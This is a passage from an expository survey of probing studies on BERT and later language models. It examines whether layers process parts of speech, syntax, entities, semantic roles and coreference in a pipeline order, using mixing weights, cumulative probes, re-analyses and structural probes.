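The length of a layer's vectors also affects its weight. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as those of the other layers, a probe must give that layer ten times the weight for it to contribute equally. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found this problem in XLNet, a later relative of BERT, whose layer 0 vectors are much shorter than the rest. An earlier study had concluded from the mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the high weight merely compensated for the short vectors, and suggest normalising the vectors before mixing them.

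BERT's vectors stay about the same size from layer to layer, so the objection is much weaker for BERT. However, Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences might affect the weights. They checked BERT-base, while the pipeline paper's main results are for BERT-large.

### How much each additional layer helps

Mixing weights don't show how many layers a probe needs before it can label an example correctly. Training a separate probe on each layer could help measure this, but information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, and later layers may discard some of what earlier ones contained. Fayyaz and colleagues saw signs of such a loss when they probed the layers of three models, including BERT, one at a time. Description length, which is higher when labels are harder to extract, fell up to the middle layers and then rose towards the last.

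Tenney and colleagues trained a series of cumulative probes instead. Probe 0 receives only the word-piece vectors, probe 1 receives layers 0 and 1, and so on up to probe L, which receives all the layers. Each probe learns its own classifier and its own mixing weights over the layers it receives. For BERT-large, that makes 25 probes per task, or 200 in total.

Successive probes are almost identical in size, since an extra layer requires only one extra mixing parameter. If the score rises, the likely reason is that the new layer contains something useful, rather than that the probe has become more powerful. The differential score is the change in F1 from one probe to the next:

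Δ(ℓ) = F1(probe ℓ) − F1(probe ℓ−1)

The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these changes:

expected layer = [1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L)]

The F1 scores come from a held-out evaluation set. The mixing weights, by contrast, come entirely from the training data.

Both sums start at layer 1, so the expected layer excludes everything the probe gets right from word pieces alone. It also excludes the mistakes that remain when the probe has all the layers. The result is roughly the average layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, among the examples for which context helps. Tenney and colleagues call it a pseudo-expectation because F1 isn't a simple average over examples. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the same formula to study how syntactic structure builds up across layers.

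### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They describe one task on a small model with three layers above the word pieces.

| Layer | Mixing weight | F1 with layers up to this one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 60 | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 85 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 86 | 1 |

centre of gravity = 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9

expected layer = (1 × 20 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 1) / (20 + 5 + 1) = 33/26 ≈ 1.27

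Layer 1 provides 20 of the 26 points but has only half the mixing weight of layer 2. Cumulative scoring credits information to the first layer that makes it available, and credits later layers only with what they add. The mixing weights instead come from a probe that can use all the layers at once. Since BERT's layers add to the vectors instead of replacing them, much of what layer 1 contributes is probably still there at layer 2, together with something new, and the probe may do best by drawing both from layer 2. The expected layer therefore leans towards where information first appears, while the centre of gravity leans towards where it is most useful to the probe.

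The starting score also affects the expected layer. Suppose that word pieces alone had scored 78 instead of 60, and that every probe that could use context had scored the same as before. The gains would be 2, 5 and 1, and the expected layer would rise from 1.27 to 1.88. Starting scores differ widely between the real tasks. In the earlier study by Tenney and colleagues, word pieces alone did far better on entity types than on relation classification.

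A late drop in the score also has the odd effect of lowering the expected layer. If layer 3 had lowered the score to 84, its gain would be −1, and the expected layer would fall to 27/24, or about 1.13. More layers shouldn't hurt in principle, because a probe can give a useless layer almost no weight. But the researchers saw such drops, especially at the last layer or two, and attributed them to probes overfitting on distracting features.

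### The order in BERT-large

On both measures, Tenney and colleagues find that BERT tends to process parts of speech earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Peters and colleagues had found that constituents came before coreference in older models, and this result extends the pattern to more tasks and a much deeper network.

This order is based on averages, and the gains for different tasks overlap a great deal, so it doesn't mean that BERT finishes tagging before it starts on constituents. For many tasks, the largest improvements come in layers 1 to 7, less than a third of the way up. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts. A probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics, so the score rises early even if the difficult examples aren't solved until much later.

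A coreference example in the paper's appendix shows how much the probe can guess without context. It links "him" to "the hurt man" from the word pieces alone, since a masculine pronoun is likely to refer to a man. The probe needs several more layers to link the full noun phrases in the same sentence to each other.

The mixing weights are concentrated much higher, in layers 9 to 20. When they have a clear peak, it tends to be at or just above the last layer that still improves the score. This fits the explanation suggested by the invented example, that a probe that can use any layer relies on those where nearly all the useful information is already present.

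As a result, the same task can have a low expected layer and a centre of gravity well into the upper half of the network. Neither number is "the layer where BERT parses". Comparing tasks is more meaningful than the layer numbers alone, but only if easy examples don't distort one task much more than another. If shortcuts solve most part-of-speech examples but few coreference examples, the expected layers will differ even if the hard cases of both tasks become solvable at the same depth.

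### Which tasks have a place in the network

Syntactic tasks are also easier to localise because their mixing weights and gains concentrate in relatively few layers. For relation classification and semantic proto-roles, the weights are close to uniform and the score improves across nearly all the layers.

Uniform weights put the centre of gravity at 12 whatever the layers contain, so it gives very little information about where these two tasks are solved. Neither task appears in the sequence given in the paper's abstract. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the spread may arise because BERT has trouble forming the right abstraction or because information about meaning is inherently harder to localise, but they don't decide between the two.

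For proto-roles, noise is another possible explanation. In the earlier study, context improved the SPR1 score by only a quarter of a point per layer, while the score has a margin of error of about one point. Probes evaluated on the same examples share some of that error, so comparing them is still somewhat informative, but gains this small are weak evidence about individual layers. Noise is a poor explanation for relation classification, where context added more than a point per layer and the margin of error was at most half a point.

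Entity recognition doesn't fit neatly into the sequence either. The abstract puts it between parsing and semantic roles, as the traditional pipeline does, and Tenney and colleagues repeated this order on their conference poster. But the paper's results section leaves entities out of the progression, as does an earlier version of the abstract on Google's research site, which goes straight from dependencies to semantic roles. The results section reports that the probe resolves many entity examples at layer 1, then improves gradually over many later layers, and that the expected layer is low. The mixing weights are only weakly concentrated in the higher layers.

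Both descriptions make sense because entity typing mixes very easy examples, such as "Google", with quite hard ones. When the name alone isn't enough, a word or two of context settles many cases, but deciding whether "Toronto" means the city or one of its teams may require the whole sentence. The researchers suggest that such distinctions account for the late gains. The expected layer is low because most examples are easy, so the abstract's placement of entity recognition after parsing is the weakest part of the claimed order.

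The researchers found the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base. They describe a "stretching effect", in which information about a task tends to concentrate at about the same relative height in both models. Information found halfway up BERT-base, at layer 6, would be near layer 12 in BERT-large.

The tasks are stretched over more layers in the larger model, which suggests that training spreads the work over whatever depth is available. If labelling dependencies took a fixed number of processing steps, it should happen at about the same layer number in both models. Part of the effect could come from the measure, however, since uniform weights give a centre of gravity of 6 in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The pattern is more convincing for tasks whose weights form a clear peak.

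### Two sentences, layer by layer

The average order in which tasks are solved could hide a lot of variation between sentences. OntoNotes annotates the same sentences for five of the tasks, so Tenney and colleagues could follow the cumulative probes for all five through a single sentence. Most words are already labeled correctly at layer 0, so the researchers used a heuristic to find ambiguous sentences and selected a few to present. They traced these sentences through a version of BERT-base that converts all text to lower case.

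One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "thoroughly beat" and Toronto is a baseball team. The other begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". The poster gives the layers at which the predictions changed.

| Words | Property | Earlier prediction | Later prediction | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toronto | semantic role | | the one affected by the action | settled by 2–3 |
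| toronto | entity type | place with a government | organisation | changes over 3–7 |
| china today | part of speech of "today" | common noun | proper noun | changes over 3–5 |
| china today | entity type | date | organisation | changes over 4–5 |
| china today | semantic role | time of the action | the one acting | considered from 6–9 |

In the first sentence, the probes initially label "toronto" as a city, its more common meaning. By layer 2 or 3 they label it as the thing that got smoked, and over the following layers the entity type changes to an organisation. Tenney and colleagues conclude that the entity type changes because of the semantic role, whereas traditional software would have fixed the entity type before assigning semantic roles.

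That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the trace shows only the timing of the two predictions, not whether one depends on the other. Other words in the sentence, such as "playoffs" and "hits", also suggest a sports team and could change the predicted entity type without the semantic role. Showing dependence would require altering the information about the role inside BERT and checking whether the predicted entity type also changed.

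In the second sentence, by contrast, the probes at first treat "today" as an ordinary noun that gives the time of the action. Later they treat "china today" as the name of a television network, which would be the one blacking out the interview. All three labels change, but they do so in pipeline order. The part of speech starts to change first, then the entity type, then the semantic role. A strict pipeline wouldn't allow these revisions, since each step passes on a final decision, but the example doesn't show higher-level information correcting a lower-level decision.

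The later reading isn't obviously better, either. "China today blacked out a CNN interview" makes sense as a statement about what the country did today. The researchers call the city reading of "toronto" incorrect, but for "china today" they say only that the phrase is ambiguous and that the model reinterprets it. Capital letters would have helped settle the question, but this version of BERT lowercases its input.

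An example in the appendix better supports the idea that higher-level information corrects lower-level labels. One occurrence of "today" in the example is the name of a television programme. The probes first label it as a date and a common noun. By layer 4 they label it as the title of a work, and the constituent label and part of speech change to match only after that.

Each bar in the traces comes from a separately trained probe. If the prediction changes between layers 4 and 5, layer 5 may have made the right information available, or the two probes may have learned somewhat different rules. A gradual change over several layers, like the one for "toronto", is less likely to be an accident of training than a sudden change at one layer. Even then, only the probes' predictions change, because BERT itself never outputs an entity type that it could revise.

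It is unclear how common such reversals are. Tenney and colleagues wrote in the earlier abstract that the encoder "occasionally inverts the order", while the published abstract says that the model can and often does adjust the pipeline. The examples prove that the model can do this, but not that it often does, because the researchers selected a few ambiguous sentences and didn't report a rate for the whole corpus.

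If reversals turn out to be common, the comparison with a classical pipeline becomes looser but more interesting. BERT would resemble software that keeps several analyses open and uses later information to choose between them. According to the history that Niu, Lu and Penn give, early machine translation researchers wanted something close to this from their separate stages.

### The limits that the researchers set

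Tenney and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. Because probing has general limits, they recommend combining it with tests of how a model behaves on carefully chosen sentences.

They also studied only BERT and said further work would have to determine whether the trends hold for other encoders. Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT-base with XLNet and ELECTRA, using each layer's description length instead of mixing weights, and found that at least the depth of the information varies. Linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA.

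They suspect the training task is responsible. BERT and XLNet have to recover the original words in their last layers, which may require them to discard some context. ELECTRA learns to detect words that another network has replaced, so context remains useful through the last layer. For newer generative models such as Llama and OLMo, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites evidence that the shift from surface features to abstract ones comes earlier than in previous architectures.

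These differences concern where information is located in a model, and the order of the tasks could stay the same despite them. A more direct problem is that the order depends on gaps between averages, and some of those gaps are between neighbouring tasks with different datasets and different shares of easy examples. Later re-analyses tested whether the gaps are reliable.

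## Does the layer order hold up?

The pipeline claim is based on one style of probe and two averages per task. If BERT processes language in that order, other probes, tasks and languages should give roughly the same sequence. Researchers have tried all three since 2019, and their results mostly support the two ends of the sequence, with simple properties of words in the lower layers and coreference in the higher ones. The order in between is much less clear.

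### Ten tasks about whole sentences

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) used a simpler method than the pipeline paper and reached a similar conclusion. They trained a separate classifier on each of BERT-base's 12 layers, without mixing layers. Each classifier received one vector per sentence, taken from a special marker that BERT puts before the first word. The marker has no meaning of its own, but attention lets it gather information from the whole sentence.

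The ten tasks come from an existing test collection, which divides them into three categories.

| Task | Category | Score at layer 1 | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which words occur | surface | 24.9 | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntactic tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top constituents | syntactic | 63.6 | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
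| Two neighbouring words swapped? | syntactic | 50.3 | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense of the main verb | semantic | 82.2 | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural? | semantic | 77.6 | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Object singular or plural? | semantic | 76.7 | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random? | semantic | 49.9 | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Two coordinated clauses swapped? | semantic | 53.9 | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

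Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT has surface information in its lower layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. Performance on the surface tasks fits this order well, peaking at layers 3 and 4 and then declining. By layer 12, a BERT with random weights is 21 points better than the trained one at predicting sentence length. The researchers suggest that training makes BERT store more complex information in place of such basic features.

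The other eight tasks are harder to tell apart. The score for tense stays between 89.5 and 90.0 from layer 5 to layer 12, and its best layer is only a tenth of a point above the next best.

Another experiment in the same paper fits the hierarchy less well. Jawahar and colleagues took 3,000 short phrases, such as noun and verb phrases, and 500 stretches of text that aren't phrases, and clustered their vectors by similarity without using labels. The clusters matched the phrase types best at layer 1, with an agreement score of 0.38, compared with 0.20 at layer 6 and 0.19 at layer 12. By this test, syntactic information is clearest in the lowest layer. The two results can both be right, but if so, which layers count as syntactic depends on the method, because clustering picks up whatever differences dominate the vectors, while a trained classifier can also find faint ones.

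The results also depend on the test sentences. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" despite the singular noun in between. Jawahar and colleagues masked the verb and trained classifiers on its vector to predict its number. When no noun of the opposite number intervened, the score was already 90.9 at layer 1 and peaked at 95.7 at layer 8. With one such noun, it rose from 40.4 at layer 1 to a peak of 75.7, also at layer 8. With four, it rose from 20 to only 48.9, at layer 9. The grammatical rule is the same in every case, so a test set with more easy sentences would make it look as if the lowest layers were enough to handle agreement.

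### Counting the pairs in order

To check the three-level claim, Niu and colleagues numbered the surface, syntactic and semantic categories from 1 to 3 and used Kendall's tau to compare these numbers with each task's best layer. Tau is the number of task pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, scaled and adjusted for ties. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when neither order is more common.

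Tau was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The researchers also assigned each task a different layer to maximize combined accuracy. Tau was then 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them.

The best layers in the table explain the drop. All 16 pairs of a surface and a deeper task are in the predicted order, but only eight of the 15 pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task are. Three of the others are reversed and four are tied.

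One of the paper's reviewers questioned the task labels, and Niu and colleagues agreed that tense and number arguably belong to syntax or word form. Putting tense, subject number and object number in the syntactic group helps the claim they were criticising. Ten of the 12 pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task are then in the claimed order, the other two are tied, and tau is about 0.60.

However, that leaves only two tasks to represent meaning. One of them, spotting a randomly replaced word, closely resembles part of BERT's training, so its peak at the last layer may reflect that resemblance more than meaning. Results from ten tasks with debatable labels can support a gap between surface features and everything else, but they can't settle whether syntax comes before semantics.

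### When spread looks like depth

Niu and colleagues then calculated Pearson's correlation for the eight tasks of Tenney and colleagues. This correlation is 1 or −1 when two sets of numbers, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a straight line. The pipeline order correlated very strongly with the expected layer (0.933) but only weakly with the centre of gravity (0.319). With eight tasks, a correlation of 0.319 could easily arise by chance.

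The low correlation is a slightly unfair test of the original claim. Niu and colleagues put proto-roles and relation classification at the end of the order, along with coreference, but Tenney and colleagues had left those two tasks out of their sequence. Both tasks have nearly uniform mixing weights, which lower the correlation.

The high figure has a more serious problem. Suppose that each of BERT-large's 24 layers improves a task's score by the same amount. The expected layer is then

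(1 + 2 + … + 24) / 24 = 12.5

A task whose gains are spread evenly across the layers has no particular location, but it appears to come later than any task whose gains are concentrated in the lower half. Niu and colleagues measured how concentrated each task's gains were, and found that concentration correlated with the pipeline order (−0.869) almost as strongly as the expected layer did. The apparent order from early to late may therefore largely reflect how spread out each task's gains are.

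Easy examples can produce the same effect. As an invented case, let a share p of a task's gain come at layer 1, from examples that need only a little context, and let the rest come evenly from all 24 layers. Then

expected layer = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 12.5

| Share of the gain from easy examples | Expected layer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6.75 |
| 20% | 10.2 |

In this hypothetical case, BERT handles the hard examples of all three tasks the same way, yet the tasks still fall into a clear order. The real data partly resemble this. Niu and colleagues report that the largest gain comes within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at the first layer for six of them.

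The real gains aren't perfectly even beyond the first layers, so this alone doesn't show that the order is an illusion. Niu and colleagues tried a measure that ignores the size of the gains. They read the gains off the published charts, ranked the 24 layers from largest gain to smallest, and computed how closely this ranking matched the order of the layers. A value near 1 means that almost every layer helps less than the one below it, as expected for a shallow task.

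| Task | Tau |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entity types | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relation classification | 0.261 |

The overall trend holds, with a correlation of −0.793 between these values and the pipeline order. But coreference now looks shallower than entity types and semantic roles, and dependencies look shallower than constituents.

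Niu and colleagues also call averaging layer numbers a statistical fallacy, since the numbers only give an order. This objection seems weaker, because layers are successive steps with the same design, so an average depth has some meaning even if some steps may do more than others. The problem of spread is enough to support their verdict that the evidence for a pipeline is "at best, inconclusive". They argue that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

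### A probe that weighs words and layers

The mixing weights in the pipeline paper are the same for every sentence in a task. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that computes new weights for each sentence, first over the words and then over the layers.

At each layer, a small recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence, gives every token a weight. The probe uses these to combine the layer's token vectors into one vector. It then weighs the resulting layer vectors against each other and adds them up:

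token weights at layer ℓ = softmax(w · RNN(H(ℓ)))

v(ℓ) = sum over tokens of (token weight × token vector)

layer weights = softmax(u · v(ℓ)), taken over all layers

Here H(ℓ) contains all the token vectors at layer ℓ, and the probe learns the vectors w and u. A small neural network makes the prediction from the weighted sum of the v(ℓ). The layer and token weights show which layers of the network and which tokens in the sentence the probe uses most.

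Niu and colleagues ran GridLoc on the ten sentence-level tasks with BERT-base, using 20 random seeds and recording 30 training rounds per seed, which gave 600 results per task. They compared the most heavily weighted layer in each result with the three categories. Tau was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks, much the same pattern as before.

The repeated runs reduce the influence of chance in training, but they still cover only ten tasks, with the same disputed labels. The 600 results also include early rounds of training. In one run the researchers show, the layer weights took about 15 rounds to settle, and including unsettled weights probably weakens any real correlation.

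A single layer number per task doesn't show how much the most heavily weighted layer varies between sentences or between random seeds. Across sentences, its standard deviation is more than one layer for six of the ten tasks, and 2.4 layers for tense. Some of this variation comes from the probe, since the standard deviation on the swapped-words task was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another.

The token weights are far steadier. For tense, GridLoc gives the most weight at every layer to the verb or the word piece that carries its ending. For the subject's number, it gives the most weight to the subject noun. Tree depth is the exception, because the words with the most weight change from layer to layer, with prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues take this to mean that part-of-speech information, which is one level of the pipeline, is spread over several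 layers. That goes somewhat beyond the result, because the weights show only which words help the probe at each layer. A preposition could be useful at layer 3 without BERT identifying it as a preposition there.

### The same probes in Dutch

Tenney and colleagues had tested only English. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) applied edge probing to Dutch. They compared BERTje, a BERT trained only on Dutch, with mBERT. Both models have 12 layers. They probed for parts of speech, dependency labels, entity types and coreference, using two datasets for each of the first two.

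They found a roughly similar order in both models, but the match is loose. They summarise the English order as parts of speech, entities, dependencies and coreference, while the abstract of the pipeline paper places parsing before entities. Accuracy on the entity task also varies too little to show clearly where entities belong in the order. It ranges only from 97.9% to 99.1%, compared with 63.0% to 72.9% on coreference.

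The results for parts of speech and dependencies were much the same on encyclopedia articles and news. This makes it less likely that differences in genre between datasets produced the English layer order.

The mixing weights always peaked at an earlier layer in mBERT than in BERTje. De Vries and colleagues suggest that mBERT has to start turning general information back into specific word pieces sooner because it has a large vocabulary and covers many languages. They didn't test this explanation, and the two models also learned from different texts. Still, the earlier peaks are a reason not to apply layer numbers from one model to another, even when both have 12 layers.

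To look within a single task, De Vries and colleagues trained a part-of-speech probe on each layer of the two models, from layer 0 to layer 12, for 26 probes in total. For 85% of the 11,581 test words, all 26 probes gave the correct tag. The researchers analysed the other 1,720 words, which at least one probe got wrong.

Among these words, the probes got better at identifying closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, over the first six layers and then mostly held steady. They improved quickly on nouns and kept improving for longer on verbs. Adjectives and adverbs became easier to identify at first, then harder in the later layers. The probes misclassified verbs as determiners more often in the first half of the network and confused nouns with adjectives more often in the second half.

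The predicted label for a single word could change back and forth between layers. "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") is an adjective, but the BERTje probes labelled it a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 and an adjective at all the others. The researchers point out that the word has something in common with a name.

Some of these reversals must be noise, since each probe is trained separately and one error among 26 was enough to include a word. The different curves for whole word classes are less likely to be noise. Part-of-speech tagging combines decisions that become easy, and sometimes difficult again, at different depths, so it is not a single step in the pipeline.

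### Giving the probe the word as well

When adjectives become harder to identify in BERT's upper layers, the model may have lost information drawn from the context. Or it may have kept that information and lost the identity of the word, which is often enough to determine the part of speech. A probe on a single layer can't distinguish between these explanations.

Conditional probing can. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the probe the context-free word vector B alongside the vector φ from the layer under study. The usual comparison with a baseline is

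performance(φ) − performance(B)

The conditional version is

performance([B; φ]) − performance([B; 0])

The brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end, and the 0 is a row of zeros that keeps the input the same length. Since the probe always has the word, a layer's score no longer drops when the layer has lost information about the word, and it reflects only what the layer adds.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on the 12-layer RoBERTa model and measured how many bits of uncertainty about the label remained, so lower scores are better.

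| Property | Best layer alone | Layer 12 alone | Best layer with word vector | Layer 12 with word vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.117 (layer 4) | 0.161 | 0.108 (layer 8) | 0.116 |
| Dependency labels | 0.627 (layer 4) | 0.746 | 0.593 (layer 4) | 0.682 |
| Entity types | 0.167 (layers 4–6) | 0.191 | 0.163 (layer 5) | 0.185 |
| Sentiment | 0.462 (layer 7) | 0.583 | 0.451 (layer 7) | 0.563 |

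Including the word vector moves the best layer for parts of speech from 4 to 8 and removes most of the later decline. Layer 8 is hardly a peak, because the results for layers 3 to 11 are all within 0.003 bits of each other. RoBERTa encodes the context-dependent information about parts of speech early and then retains it. The change of baseline makes almost no difference for entity types and sentiment.

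Conditional probing also resolves a question left open by Hewitt and Liang's work on ELMo, where the first layer did better on part-of-speech accuracy and the second on selectivity. The first layer leads by 0.20 bits to 0.16 in the usual comparison, but only by 0.22 to 0.20 with conditional probing.

These results weaken any ranking based on the best single layer, including the one by Jawahar and colleagues. They matter less for the expected layer, since cumulative probes can always use layer 0. They also show that little of the pipeline appears in some models. Probes on single layers of RoBERTa do best at layer 4 for parts of speech, dependency labels and entity types, and at a later layer only for sentiment, which is a judgement about a whole sentence.

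### Newer encoders and decoders

The broadest recent layer study, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, covers 25 models, including encoders such as BERT and the later DeBERTa V3, and decoders (models that generate text from left to right) such as Llama 3.1 8B. Its probes predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

Linear probes identified English inflection with about 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy on the dictionary form started at 80 to 100% and fell with depth, most steeply in the encoders. Control tasks with random labels suggested that the probes largely memorised the dictionary forms, but not the inflections. The researchers suggest that models keep grammatical features but lose information about the exact word as the vectors take in more context. They add that part of the contrast may arise because there are far more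 dictionary forms than inflections, which makes dictionary forms harder to identify.

Two properties are too few to confirm or refute a five-step pipeline, but the result on inflection casts doubt on where Jawahar and colleagues placed tense. In their data, the score for tense rose until layer 9. Their classifier read the marker at the start of the sentence, while the newer probes read the inflected word itself, where the information is available from the earliest layers. GridLoc, which can select the words it uses, selects the verb. Much of the rise may reflect how many layers it takes for information about tense to reach the marker.

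A syntactic effect can also extend through almost all the layers of a modern decoder. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tested 13 such models for an effect predicted by the theory of phases, in which grammar builds sentences in chunks. It compared finite clauses, which have a tensed verb, with infinitival and bare ones. Finite clauses produced the largest separation in all 13 models, and the effect was statistically significant at a median of 94% of the layers, with a low of 63% in one model. The smaller effect for infinitival clauses was more confined to particular layers. Later layers may just be passing the information on, but the result doesn't support a separate syntactic zone.

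Belief in the pipeline has persisted nonetheless. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls it the "emergent consensus" that language models process syntax before semantics, and reports that a geometric method partly confirms this. "Consensus" seems too strong, because Niu and colleagues, whom the paper lists among the earlier probing work, found the evidence inconclusive in the main re-analysis of the question.

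### A tendency or a pipeline?

The best evidence for a layer order in BERT may come from *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019). Liu, Gardner and colleagues wanted to know which layers are most useful across a wide range of tasks, and weren't looking for a pipeline. They trained linear probes on every layer of BERT-base and BERT-large and published all the scores. The last column below lists the BERT-large layers that score within one point of the best.

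| Task | Best layer, BERT-base | Best layer, BERT-large | Within one point, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 6 | 13 and 14 | 5–20 |
| Innermost constituent around a word | 7 | 15 | 11–20 |
| Syntactic dependency labels | 8 | 16 | 13–19 |
| Semantic dependency labels | 8 | 15 | 14–18 |
| Entity types | 9 | 17 | 13–20 |
| Coreference | 11 | 21 | 19–22 |

The best layers follow the textbook order quite closely in both models. Identifying them doesn't involve calculating an expected layer, so evenly spread gains can't create this pattern. The match is also unlikely to be pure coincidence.

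The evidence that the layers form separate stages is much weaker than the evidence for their order. The layers that do nearly as well as the best one at identifying parts of speech include the best layers for every other task except coreference. Loss of word identity in the higher layers may also contribute to the early peak for parts of speech, as it did in RoBERTa.

Coreference has the strongest evidence for a distinct place in the layer order. In BERT-large, its score barely changes from layer 0 (73.8) to layer 17 (75.9), then climbs to 81.1 at layer 21. In BERT-base, its scores vary by less than two points across all layers, so the peak at layer 11 is weak evidence.

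The step from syntax to semantics is the weakest part of the layer order. Syntactic and semantic dependency labeling are a good comparison because both tasks give the probe two linked words and ask it to label the link. The two tasks peak at the same layer in BERT-base, and the semantic task peaks one layer earlier in BERT-large. Another task in the study, labeling the meaning of each word in context, peaks together with part-of-speech tagging.

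The tasks that rely on higher layers may be the ones that need more context. A part of speech often depends only on the word and its neighbours, while a dependency label depends on the structure of a clause, and coreference on expressions that can be far apart. This would also explain why verb agreement takes more layers when other nouns come between the subject and the verb. If so, the layers follow a rough order from local to wide context, with a great deal of overlap, and the traditional pipeline happens to arrange its steps in a similar way.

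Liu and colleagues were wary of describing the upper layers as semantic. They thought some semantic information probably appears there only because it happens to help predict words. They also found that the best Transformer layer varied by task and was usually near the middle, and that a weighted mixture of layers did better on most tasks. A pipeline would also require later steps to use the results of earlier ones, and none of these studies tested whether this happens in BERT.

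## Recovering a sentence's tree from distances between word vectors

An edge probe classifies the relation between two given words. It doesn't have to find which words belong together, and it can label each pair separately from the rest of the sentence. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested the more demanding idea that word vectors encode the whole dependency tree as distances, so that words close together in the tree are also close in some part of the vector space.

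Hewitt's blog post on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The sentence contains the consecutive words "the store was out of food," but the chef is the one without food. The tree shows this because "chef" is one link from "was," while "store" is four links away. A complete list of these distances is enough to draw the tree, since two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is one.

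### One matrix for every sentence

The structural probe consists of a single matrix, B. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words at some layer, the probe multiplies their difference by B and takes the squared length of the result:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The matrix B can discard some directions of the vector space and stretch others. This matters because a word's vector also stores its meaning and much else, so there is no reason to expect the raw distances to match a tree. The directions that B keeps form the syntactic subspace.

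Hewitt and Manning train B on sentences with known trees, leaving the language model frozen. They minimise

L(B) = Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ |d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)²|

Here d_T is the tree distance between words wᵢ and wⱼ, and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|², the number of ordered word pairs including each word paired with itself, keeps long sentences from dominating the training. The training does not use the labels or directions of the links.

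The researchers turn the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to link the two closest words, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop.

In "the cat sleeps", "the" depends on "cat" and "cat" depends on "sleeps". Suppose B places "cat" at (0,0), "the" at (1,0) and "sleeps" at (0,1).

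| Pair | Squared distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| the, cat | 1² + 0² = 1 | 1 |
| cat, sleeps | 0² + 1² = 1 | 1 |
| the, sleeps | 1² + 1² = 2 | 2 |

The match is exact, so the loss is zero. Real predictions are less exact. If the predicted squared distances were 1.3, 0.8 and 1.9, the loss for this sentence would be 2 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/9, or about 0.13. The minimum spanning tree would still be correct, because both true links would still be shorter than the distance between "the" and "sleeps".

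Distances don't show which of two linked words is the head, so Hewitt and Manning train a second probe, with its own matrix B, to predict each word's depth. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root. The squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² should equal the depth of word i, and the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

The positions above would give the wrong depths, since "cat" lies at the origin and would be the root. Moving all three words by the same amount can fix this without changing any distance. With "sleeps" at (0,0), "cat" at (0,−1) and "the" at (1,−1), the squared lengths are 0, 1 and 2, which are the correct depths. Since the distances don't determine where the origin is, the depth probe tests an additional claim about the vectors.

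### Why the distance has to be squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances consistently worked better than ordinary ones, but left the reason to future work. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gave a geometric explanation.

If ordinary distances between word vectors had to equal tree distances, then in "the cat sleeps", the vectors for "the" and "sleeps" would each be at distance 1 from the vector for "cat" and 2 from each other. The three vectors would have to lie on a straight line, with "cat" in the middle.

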